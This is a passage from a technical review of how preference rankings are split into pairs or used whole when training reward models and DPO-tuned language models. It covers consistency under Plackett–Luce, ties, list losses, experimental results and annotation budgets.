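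Best against a random other does not use fixed positions, but it is consistent because best against each other reply is. Every lower reply is equally likely to be chosen, so the random draw reduces the amount of data without changing the proportions. The random draw therefore gives unbiased comparisons under Plackett–Luce, unlike the widest contrast, which also stores one pair per ranking.

Consistency alone doesn't determine how much weight each pair should get. With equal weights, the judge's first choice in a ranking of four accounts for half the total weight, because it appears in three of the six pairs. Khetan and Oh recommend dividing each pair's weight by the number of items ranked below the preferred one. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, the three pairs in which A is preferred get a weight of 1/3 each, the two in which B is preferred get 1/2 each, and "C over D" gets 1, so each of the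 judge's three choices counts equally. In simulations with 1,024 items, in which each judge ranked the top few out of 128, these weights were as accurate as fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly, and equal weights were less accurate. The InstructGPT loss uses equal weights within a ranking, so under the Plackett–Luce model it loses some accuracy but is still consistent.

### What the results assume

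The theorems assume that the judges share one set of true scores, rank every item, and make errors that follow a particular distribution. They also cover a fixed list of items that many people rank, such as kinds of sushi. In preference data, most replies appear in only one ranking, so a reward model has to generalize from one text to another. The bias remains, because a network trained on unlimited distorted comparisons would still learn distorted scores. With realistic amounts of data, though, the bias may matter less than the network's other errors.

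Which rules are consistent depends on how the errors are assumed to be distributed. Plackett–Luce corresponds to noise with a lopsided distribution, the Gumbel. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed instead, all pairs is the only consistent fixed-position rule. Flipping the Gumbel distribution reverses the condition, so a rule that compares an item with any higher item must compare it with every higher one. Comparing the worst reply with each of the others is then consistent, but comparing the best with each of the others isn't. Best against worst is inconsistent in every model of this family when there are three or more items. Of the five rules, only all pairs is consistent in all of these models, because it compares every two replies wherever they rank.

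Real rankings do seem to depart from the Plackett–Luce model. The 2013 study ran its methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. On artificial data generated from Plackett–Luce, taking all pairs had been at least as accurate as a standard algorithm for fitting the whole ranking. On the sushi data it was less accurate, and the method that used only neighbouring pairs did not converge. Azari Soufiani and colleagues think the main reason is that Plackett–Luce fits the sushi data badly. The test also favoured the standard algorithm, because the "true" scores were that algorithm's output on the full dataset.

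**Ties.** Suppose judges of the same three replies identify the worst one and treat the other two as tied. Each judgement then gives two pairs, one for each tied reply over the worst. Under Plackett–Luce, A wins 73% of its recorded comparisons with B and 85% of those with C, when the true figures are 67% and 80%. If judges instead identify the best reply and treat the other two as tied, each judgement pairs the best reply with each of the others, and the win rates are unbiased.

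Khetan and Oh's general rule for such cases is that a preferred item's pairs are safe to use only if its place relative to *all* the other items is known. The ranking "A, then B and C tied, then D" gives five pairs, but only the three that rank A first are safe. Adding B over D and C over D makes the estimates inconsistent.

This result assumes that the pattern of ties does not depend on the replies, as when a form asks every judge for only the best or only the worst. But most real ties happen because two replies seem close. Suppose again that A has a true 67% chance of beating B, and that the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference in score is less than 1. Then 42% of the comparisons are ties, and A wins 73% of the rest. Throwing away ties therefore exaggerates the gap, even when judges compare only pairs. One remedy is to model the ties. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes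 a software package that does this with an extension of Plackett–Luce.

**Loops.** Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, define *stochastic transitivity* as the condition that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies it, but a group of judges need not. The seven voters from the discussion of ranked pairs, whose majorities form a loop, are an example: three chose the order A, B, C, two chose B, C, A, and two chose C, A, B. The pairs that reach the training data depend heavily on the rule:

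| Rule | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5–2 | 5–2 | 4–3 |
| Best against each other reply | 3–2 | 2–2 | 2–3 |
| Neighbours only | 5–0 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| Best against worst | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–3 |

Using all pairs reproduces the voters' head-to-head results, as it will for any group of judges who rank all the replies. Comparing the best reply with each of the others turns a narrow majority for C over A into a narrow one for A over C. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking leaves out all the dissent, and comparing only the best with the worst reverses every majority.

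The example is deliberately extreme, and most sets of replies probably have a clearer order. No rule for turning rankings into pairs can make Bradley–Terry scores fit a loop. But a developer who suspects that judges disagree because they value different things, and not just because of noise, has a good reason to store the whole ranking and train on all the pairs.

### Which pairs to use for DPO

A reward model should recover the scores. DPO instead trains a language model to write better replies, and pairs that exaggerate the gap between two replies may work well for that.

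Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied which half of the pair matters more. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often reply $y$ appears as the preferred reply and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two replies in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the best possible model under the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

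DPO raises the probability of a reply to the extent that it appears more often as preferred than as rejected. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected replies come from the starting model, the last two distributions in the formula cancel. The trained model then reproduces the preferred replies, so it is unlikely to become much better than they are. The formula is only a guide for replies from one ranking, because they are not independent draws.

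Experiments by Pan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Improving the preferred replies while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently improved the model, but changing only the quality of the rejected replies made little difference. Better replies also helped when the quality gap between preferred and rejected replies stayed the same. Pan and colleagues conclude that widening the gap helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred replies.

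This counts against using all pairs in DPO. In the ranking A, B, C, D, the third-best reply is the preferred one in "C over D", and training on that pair alone teaches the model to favour C. The harm is limited because C is rejected in two other pairs, but part of the training still goes to ranking replies that the model should not write. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this argument about strategies for solving reasoning problems. Its first stage pairs the best of K strategies with each alternative, which gives K − 1 pairs per problem. Its second stage mostly compares an original and a refined attempt with the same strategy, so those pairs teach the model how to carry out a strategy, not which one to choose.

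A developer who always uses the best reply as the preferred one still has to choose the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this choice with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first paired the best reply with the worst, as scored by a reward model, and increased the number of replies per prompt from 5 to 200. The trained models did not improve reliably as the number grew, and some got worse, even though more replies should give a better best reply.

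The team then generated 200 replies per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven replies make 21 possible pairs, so the team trained 21 versions of each model, 84 in total. The preferred reply worked best when it was the highest-scoring one or about two standard deviations above the mean. The rejected reply worked best when it was about two standard deviations below the mean rather than the lowest-scoring one.

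Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies, when the preferred reply in each training pair was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected reply was two below. Pairing the best reply with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points lower. When the rejected reply was nearly as good as the preferred one (one standard deviation above the mean against two), the win rate was only 34.63%. Best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the pairings the team tracked, which suggests that they were too easy and that the model overfitted to them.

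Xiao and colleagues' result can be reconciled with the apparently conflicting finding that the rejected reply matters little. Both can hold if the rejected reply only has to be clearly worse than the preferred one. Under the DPO formula, two very similar replies should give a poor result, because the ratio is then close to 1 and there is little to learn. Once the gap is wide, making the rejected reply even worse adds little or, at the extreme, does some harm.

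The warning about the very worst reply also depends on K. If scores follow a normal curve, the lowest of 200 replies averages about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five about 1.2, and the lowest of four about 1.0. With only a handful of replies, pairing the best with the worst therefore rarely reaches the region where Xiao and colleagues found trouble. They recommend rejecting the lowest of five random replies and preferring the best of as many as the budget allows. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although on these figures it averages only 1.2 below, so the exact position is probably not critical.

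The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes DPO data built from four replies per prompt. A judge model scored the replies, and the team paired the highest with the lowest. When replies tied, the team drew one preferred reply from those with the highest score and up to two rejected replies from those with the lowest. It also dropped any pair in which one reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because DPO can otherwise train a model to favor replies for their length.

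The pairs depend on whoever or whatever ranks the replies. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tested whether a judge helps on hard questions for which a model had produced both correct and incorrect answers. One version of the DPO data paired a correct answer with an incorrect one at random, and in the other the model itself judged which answers to pair. Training on the judged pairs kept improving results for longer, so the model's judgments added useful information beyond which answers were correct.

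Training on pairs from a poor ranking can make a model worse. Some methods rank replies without a judge, using DPO's implicit score, which measures how much more probable a reply is under the trained model than under the starting model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that training on such pairs may improve the DPO loss while the replies get worse for the user they are meant to suit. In that case the model is learning from its own existing preferences, and a large gap between two replies' scores shows only that the model is confident.

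### Rankings made from ratings

The judge model in the LLM-jp-4 work scored each reply, and the ranking came from sorting the scores. Rating replies is not quite the same as comparing them, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) has the data to examine the difference. Its annotators rated two replies on a five-point scale, then stated which was better and by how much. They had to pick one unless both replies were too bad to compare.

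In the team's early experiments, Bradley–Terry reward models trained on pairs converted from ratings were weaker than those trained on directly collected preferences, probably because a five-point scale is coarse. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which a conversion from ratings would treat as ties. Conversely, 7.4% of the samples had different ratings but no overall preference.

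Direct comparisons also needed a lot of cleaning. The team gave each task to three to five annotators and averaged the three most similar answers. It dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% of samples whose average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but some of that rise automatically follows from removing cases on which people disagreed. Removing near-ties should also make the remaining gaps look wider than they are, as in the earlier calculation.

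The team trained one reward model to predict the helpfulness rating directly and others on the preferences. It tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The rating model got 93.0%. A plain Bradley–Terry model got 91.5%, and one that multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference got 92.7%. Starting from the rating model and training it on the strength-weighted pairs gave 93.7%. The ratings were therefore good training data, and the weakness came from converting them into pairs. Much of that weakness came from losing the size of the gap between the two replies, which a developer can store in one extra column.

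## Training on the whole ranking

A developer can train on a whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes doing this by fitting the Plackett–Luce model to each ranking. Training then uses a *list loss*, which scores all K replies together.

### A ranking as repeated choice

Because Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining reply, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the chances of those choices:

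$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The product stops at K − 1 because the last pick has only one candidate. With two replies, the product has a single factor, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose replies A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so their $e^{r}$ values are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The list loss is the negative logarithm of this, 0.72.

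Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the three pairs gives a different number, 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. This is the chance that three independent comparisons would all agree with the ranking. It isn't the probability of the ranking, because in a ranking the order of the third pair follows from the other two. With these scores, independent comparisons would form a loop 12.7% of the time, so the products for the six possible rankings add up to only 0.873. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives A, B, C a value of 0.539, which still doesn't match the ranking's probability.

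Each of the three pair probabilities is correct by itself, so training on all pairs still finds the right scores under Plackett–Luce. Statisticians call the product of these probabilities a *composite likelihood*.

Some losses called "listwise" also use such products. Despite its name, *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) uses a pair loss. It compares one preferred item with each of several rejected ones and multiplies the pair probabilities as if they were independent. In the example, that gives A a 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 chance of beating both B and C, while the Plackett–Luce figure is 0.665.

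### What the whole ranking adds in theory

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the estimates from full rankings and from split pairs both converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows. The full-ranking estimate is *asymptotically more efficient*, meaning that with enough data its random error is smaller. In the paper's simulation with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking estimate also had the smaller error, and the difference was larger at K = 9 than at K = 4.

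The theorem doesn't say how large the advantage is, but the standard variance formulas give a simple answer when all the replies have the same true score. To match the accuracy of the full-ranking estimate, split pairs then need more rankings by a factor of

$$\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

That is about 4% more rankings at K = 3, 6% at K = 4, 9% at K = 5 and 14% at K = 9, and never more than a third in this case. The figures will change when the true scores differ, but they suggest a modest gain for a developer with short rankings. The developer can also get some of that gain without a list loss, because Khetan and Oh's weights for pairs matched the full Plackett–Luce fit in their simulations.

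The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. If they don't, the full-ranking estimate loses its guarantee, while training on all pairs still reproduces the head-to-head results of judges who rank every reply.

The second assumption is that the score is a linear function of fixed, known features of the context and reply. For a language model, this means freezing the network and fitting only its last layer. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which changes the features, and Zhu and colleagues list this case among their open questions. The theorem therefore does not show which loss leads a neural network to better features, or which overfits less on a few thousand rankings. Their guarantees for limited data don't favour full rankings either. The error bound for the full-ranking estimate has an extra factor of K²,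 though they think a tighter proof would remove it.

Better scores also don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible replies in which always choosing the highest-scoring reply falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward model learns from. This happens because the estimated scores of replies that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. They prove that marking down such replies fixes this, for full rankings as well as pairs.

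### List losses for language models

The list version of DPO puts DPO's implicit score, $\beta g(y)$ in the earlier notation, into the Plackett–Luce formula:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta g(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta g(y_j)}}.$$

As with pairs, $Z(x)$ cancels only between replies to the same context, so a developer can use this loss on siblings in a conversation tree but not on replies from different branches. With K = 2, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

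*Preference Ranking Optimization* (PRO), which *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced, has the same form but a different score. It uses the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a reply, and it does not refer to a starting model:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, so $e^{s}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives those tokens. If this mean is 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.5/1.1 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.30. Training raises this probability by making the better replies more probable relative to the worse ones. PRO adds an ordinary imitation loss on the top reply, so the model learns both to write that reply and to rank it first.

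*LiPO* (2024) borrows from search engines, where the order of the first few results matters most. Its main loss, LiPO-λ, goes through every pair in the list and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$w_{ab} = \big|d(\tau_a) - d(\tau_b)\big| \times \big|G_a - G_b\big|, \qquad d(\tau) = 1/\ln(\tau + 1).$$

$G$ grows with the quality label of a reply, and $\tau$ is the reply's position when the current model sorts the list. For the same difference in quality, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets about five times the weight of a pair in positions 3 and 4. LiPO-λ is a list loss even though its formula contains only pairs, because each weight depends on where the two replies rank among all the others. The weights also change during training as the model reorders the replies.

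Other losses deal with incomplete orders. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) treats preferences as a graph and compares each reply with the group of replies it beats, so it does not need a single order for the whole list. Its loss matches a Plackett–Luce likelihood only under restrictive conditions. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes Mult-DPO, which handles several preferred and several rejected replies at once.

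### List and pair losses on the same kind of data

A fair test has to change the loss while keeping the rankings the same. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) came close to this with a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, used as a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), ranked K images of the arm by progress on a task. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train the arm with reinforcement learning.

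One version used the Plackett–Luce loss, and another split each ranking into all its pairs. Both made four queries per round, used the same K, and selected images at random. Their rankings differed because each run produced its own images. The table shows average success rates over five runs, with the Plackett–Luce version before the slash and the split-pairs version after it. In the fifth column, each of the four queries compared only two images. In the last column, the arm trained on the simulator's true reward.

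| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Two images per query | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% | 39% | 100% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% | 38% | 88% |

Split pairs did better than the list loss in six of the nine comparisons, averaging 54% against 52%. The only nominally significant difference favoured the list loss, on the button task at K = 5 (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for nine comparisons). Katkuri and colleagues cautiously read this result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, but nine independent tests with no real differences would produce at least one nominally significant result 37% of the time.

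If the theoretical gain is equivalent to 4% to 9% more rankings, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting it with five runs and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. The last two columns suggest that the loss was not the main constraint. Queries with two images worked about as well as rankings that implied three to ten pairs each, and on two of the tasks the true reward worked far better than any version that learned from the vision-language model's judgements.

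Katkuri and colleagues also tried one query per round on the drawer task, with K = 3. The list loss averaged 49% and split pairs 55%, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. Earlier work they summarize is also divided. Lee, Yi and Oh found that a method based on splitting was faster than Plackett–Luce and performed better on the same rankings. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett–Luce is less fragile than Bradley–Terry when preferences are almost certain.

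The closest language-model test is in Haldar, Xing and Song's *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026). They generated five replies to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on 1,675 rankings. They trained one model with DPO on all ten pairs from each ranking and another with list DPO, for the same number of steps. They then used rank correlation to measure how well each model's own probabilities ordered new sets of five replies, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reward model's order and 0 means none.

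| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | DPO on all pairs | List DPO | f-RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

List DPO was slightly ahead at all three model sizes. The difference is well outside the run-to-run noise for the smallest and largest models, but within it for the middle one. This is decent evidence that a list loss helps a model rank replies. It is less clear whether it helps the model write them, because the study's main test of written replies compared list methods with each other and left out DPO on pairs.

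The last column shows f-RPO, a new loss from Haldar and colleagues, in the version that uses a measure called total variation. Its lead over list DPO is several times larger than list DPO's lead over pairs. f-RPO gives each reply a weight according to its rank and applies that weight to a function of the reply's own score, rather than modeling the ranking as a series of choices. For five replies, the weights are +0.40, +0.26, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, so training pushes the top three up and the bottom two down.

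The advantage of f-RPO therefore can't come from treating the ranking as one joint event. A plausible explanation is that these models had no previous instruction training. DPO and its list version only require the model to widen the gaps between replies, whereas f-RPO rewards raising the probability of the good replies, which matters most for a model without that training. If so, the lead might shrink for models already trained to imitate good answers.

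Gains are larger in comparisons that change more than the loss. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports that three models scored 2.5, 3.1 and 4.8 points higher with its method than with DPO, averaged over six benchmarks. The method replaces the single preferred reply with a target distribution over all the candidates and also mixes several dimensions of preference, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the list loss.

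### Noise in the lower places

Plackett–Luce can accommodate a judge who is sure which reply is best but has little idea whether the third is better than the fourth. Under the model, replies with similar scores often swap places, so a near coin-toss between them adds little information and causes no bias. The objection that list losses train on both decisions matters when judges are less careful at the bottom of the ranking than the model assumes, for instance because they stop reading after choosing a favourite. The estimated scores of the lower replies then end up too close together. Splitting the ranking into all pairs does not avoid this, because the data still includes the comparison between the third and fourth replies.

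The simplest response is to ignore the order of the replies below the best one. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first Plackett–Luce factor, the chance that the best reply wins against all the rest (0.665 in the example with scores 2, 1 and 0). This may remove most of the advantage of a larger K. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that if judges name only the winner of each set, larger sets cannot give a faster rate of learning than pairs.

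LiPO-λ instead gives the lower places less weight. Haldar and colleagues kept a ranking only if each pair of neighbouring replies differed by at least 0.5 in the reward model's score, which removed 41% of the complete rankings. Their result for list DPO therefore applies to unusually clear rankings.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the whole ranking and change the loss to allow for errors in it. They suppose that the recorded ranking is wrong with some probability $\rho$ and prepare for the worst alternative:

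$$\text{robust loss} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking}),$$

where $\ell$ is the list loss. Finding the worst of all possible rankings sounds slow, since ten replies have more than 3.6 million. Wu and colleagues prove that it is always the current model's own order reversed, so a single sort is enough.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the recorded ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse has a loss of 3.72. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. Raising the scores to 20, 10 and 0 would reduce the ordinary loss almost to zero but increase the robust loss to 1.5. The correction therefore stops the model from becoming too confident in any ranking.

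Wu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, which has four replies per prompt, by corrupting the training rankings. They either swapped the two neighbouring replies with the closest ratings or moved a lower reply to first place. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs a model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, with no rankings corrupted and with all of them corrupted. The pairwise baseline used chosen–rejected pairs, so it differs from list DPO in its data as well as its loss.

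| Qwen3 model | Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | List DPO | Robust list DPO, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| | Lower reply moved to the top | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| 8 billion | Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| | Lower reply moved to the top | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

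Swapping close neighbours better imitates an unsure judge, although the swap can happen anywhere in the ranking. Even when every ranking had such a swap, list DPO lost only about 0.04, and pairwise DPO lost nearly as much. Errors at the top hurt both far more. On this evidence, uncertainty between similar replies is a weak reason to avoid list losses.

The robust loss helped most when every ranking had the wrong reply at the top, which is an extreme case. When 40% of rankings did, it improved on list DPO by only 0.008 for each model. It slightly reduced accuracy on clean rankings, and raising $\rho$ to 0.10 removed its benefit in the extreme case, so developers would have to tune $\rho$.

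Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the model generated new replies during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust correction, ranking four replies (K = 4) was no better than comparing two (K = 2). GPT-4 preferred the larger model's answers over the dataset's chosen replies 23.8% of the time after training with K = 4, and 25.0% with K = 2. With the best robust setting for each K, these rates rose to 28.9% and 27.7%, so most of the improvement also appeared with pairs.

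## More replies per prompt or more prompts

Suppose a team can pay people to read 48,000 replies. It could collect two replies to each of 24,000 prompts, or four replies to each of 12,000. The usual case for the longer rankings has three premises:

1. K replies give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four replies give six.
2. Each comparison teaches the model something.
3. Ranking K replies costs less than judging every pair separately.

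*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, gives the opposing argument. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two replies sampled from different versions of the model. Meta preferred pairs to other schemes mainly to maximize the diversity of prompts. It presumably reasoned that a chat model will face questions unlike any in its training data, and that a first comparison on a new question prepares it better than a third or fourth reply to an old one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way, but it left other schemes to future work and so did not test its choice by experiment.

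Counting comparisons overstates the gain from ranking more replies per prompt, because the comparisons from one ranking are not independent. If every order is equally likely beforehand, a choice between two replies supplies one bit of information, a ranking of three supplies log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and a ranking of four supplies log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. These are upper limits, because judges make errors. Per reply read, the limits are 0.50, 0.86 and 1.15 bits. Rankings of four give three times as many comparisons per reply as pairs do, but at most 2.3 times as much information.

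Premise 3 holds. A judge who sorts efficiently needs 4.67 decisions on average to rank four replies, instead of the six needed to compare every pair, and at most 19 to rank nine, instead of 36. The saving in reading is larger, because a judge ranking four replies sees only those four, while six separate comparisons would show 12. But a team that decides against rankings of four would rarely pay for all six comparisons. It would buy one per prompt and spend the rest of its budget on new prompts, and premise 3 doesn't establish whether that is a better use of the money.

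### What the budget counts

A fixed annotation budget can mean a fixed number of replies read, judgements made or prompts written, or a fixed amount of annotator time. (A judgement here is one decision between two replies.) With 2N replies to read, a team can rank 2N/K prompts, and the total number of comparisons is N(K − 1). That is N comparisons at K = 2 and 3N at K = 4. The other budgets give different answers:

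| Fixed budget | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2N replies read | N prompts, N comparisons | 0.67N prompts, 2N comparisons | 0.5N prompts, 3N comparisons |
| N judgements made | N prompts, N comparisons | 0.38N prompts, 1.13N comparisons | 0.21N prompts, 1.29N comparisons |
| N prompts written | N prompts, N comparisons | N prompts, 3N comparisons | N prompts, 6N comparisons |

Rankings of four look like a poor choice when judgements are scarce, because they give 29% more comparisons but cover 79% fewer prompts. Longer rankings don't reduce the number of prompts the team covers if prompts are the scarce resource instead.

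Annotator time combines all of these. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, write a budget as a sum of prices. In their problem a preference costs 1 and a true label costs more, and their method decides which to buy for each example so that the final estimate varies as little as possible. Their work is not about the number of replies, but the same bookkeeping suits rankings. If a prompt takes time $a$, reading a reply takes $b$, a decision takes $c$, and ranking K replies needs $d_K$ decisions, then $M$ ranked prompts take

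$$M\,(a + bK + c\,d_K).$$

Suppose reading a reply takes 30 seconds and a decision takes 10. If the annotator also spends three minutes writing each prompt, they can cover 14 prompts an hour with pairs or 10 with rankings of four, and the rankings give 62 comparisons instead of 14. If the prompts already exist and take 10 seconds to read, the annotator can cover 45 prompts an hour with pairs but only 20 with rankings of four. Pairs always cover more prompts, but the gap narrows as prompts take longer to produce. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, so Meta might have lost fewer prompts by using rankings than its argument implies.

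Sharing one prompt among more replies saves the most reading when the prompt is long and the replies are short. *Llama 2* lists an average of 336 tokens per prompt and 35 per summary in OpenAI's summarization data, so going from two summaries to four adds only 17% to the reading. In Meta's own data, the latest prompt averages 31 tokens and each reply 234, so going from two replies to four adds 94% if the annotator has already read the earlier turns. For chat, then, sharing a prompt saves little reading, and the number of replies read is a fair measure of reading time.

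### How long judgements take and how often judges agree

Measured times for a single pair vary enormously:

- 10 seconds to 5 minutes, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70, for the pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models.
- About 62 seconds for two summaries, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023).
- About 7 minutes for two long answers about a source document, in work by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*.
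- About 10 minutes for two researched answers, in *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web.

All of these times are for pairs, so they do not directly show how much time ranking more answers would take. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. This suggests that extra judgements take little time once someone has read two long answers carefully. A longer ranking would add more time because annotators would also have to read a third and a fourth answer.

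Agreement is harder to compare across formats because the chance level changes with K. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, two hired labelers picked the same best summary out of four 46% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, who compared two summaries, agreed 72% of the time. These figures are roughly consistent. If a reply beats any one rival often enough for two judges to agree 72% of the time, then under the Plackett–Luce model they will agree about 43% of the time when that reply faces three equally weak rivals. The two projects used different labelers and quality checks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a choice among four makes people careless.

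Close calls are a bigger problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The test had only 75 comparisons, but Meta's far larger dataset has the same pattern. Its helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one reply was rated significantly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or unclear. Three of the six pairs in a ranking of four replies are neighbours, which tend to be the closest calls, so much of what the longer ranking adds is comparisons that people repeat least reliably.

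A team can also spend its budget on having several people label the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison, to label as many comparisons as possible.

### A test with equal numbers of replies

The most direct experiment is by Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They started with the pairs in HH-RLHF and had two older language models, Curie and Alpaca, write two more replies to each context. A reward model then ranked all the replies, including the original two. They used these to build datasets of 2N replies each: N prompts with two replies, 2N/3 prompts with three, or N/2 prompts with four. They ran the comparison with N = 24,000 and N = 3,000.

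The team trained two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, using two methods. One was PRO, the list loss that also includes an imitation loss on the top reply, and the other was supervised fine-tuning on the top reply alone. Each run lasted 4,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. A second reward model scored the trained models' replies, and the table gives the average scores for equal budgets.

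| Model and method | K = 2, N = 24,000 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 2, N = 3,000 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 | 50.13 | 50.76 | 52.28 |
| OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 | 50.47 | 51.26 | 51.93 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 | 53.31 | 53.00 | 55.25 |
| LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 | 53.80 | 53.74 | 55.05 |

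Four replies per prompt scored higher than two in all eight comparisons, by 1.25 to 2.43 points. Three replies scored higher than two in six of the eight. Both exceptions used LLaMA-7B with N = 3,000, where PRO scored 53.00 with three replies and 53.31 with two, and supervised training scored 53.74 with three and 53.80 with two.

Neither exception is strong evidence, because the LLaMA-7B results come from one run each and vary a lot. With PRO and three replies, for instance, the score was 54.74 with 1,500 prompts and 53.00 after 500 more were added. The gain from two replies to three at N = 24,000 (55.16 to 55.89) could also be noise. The advantage of four replies is more credible, since it appears with both models, both methods and both budgets. GPT-4 also compared replies from the LLaMA-7B models and each time favoured those from models trained on longer rankings.

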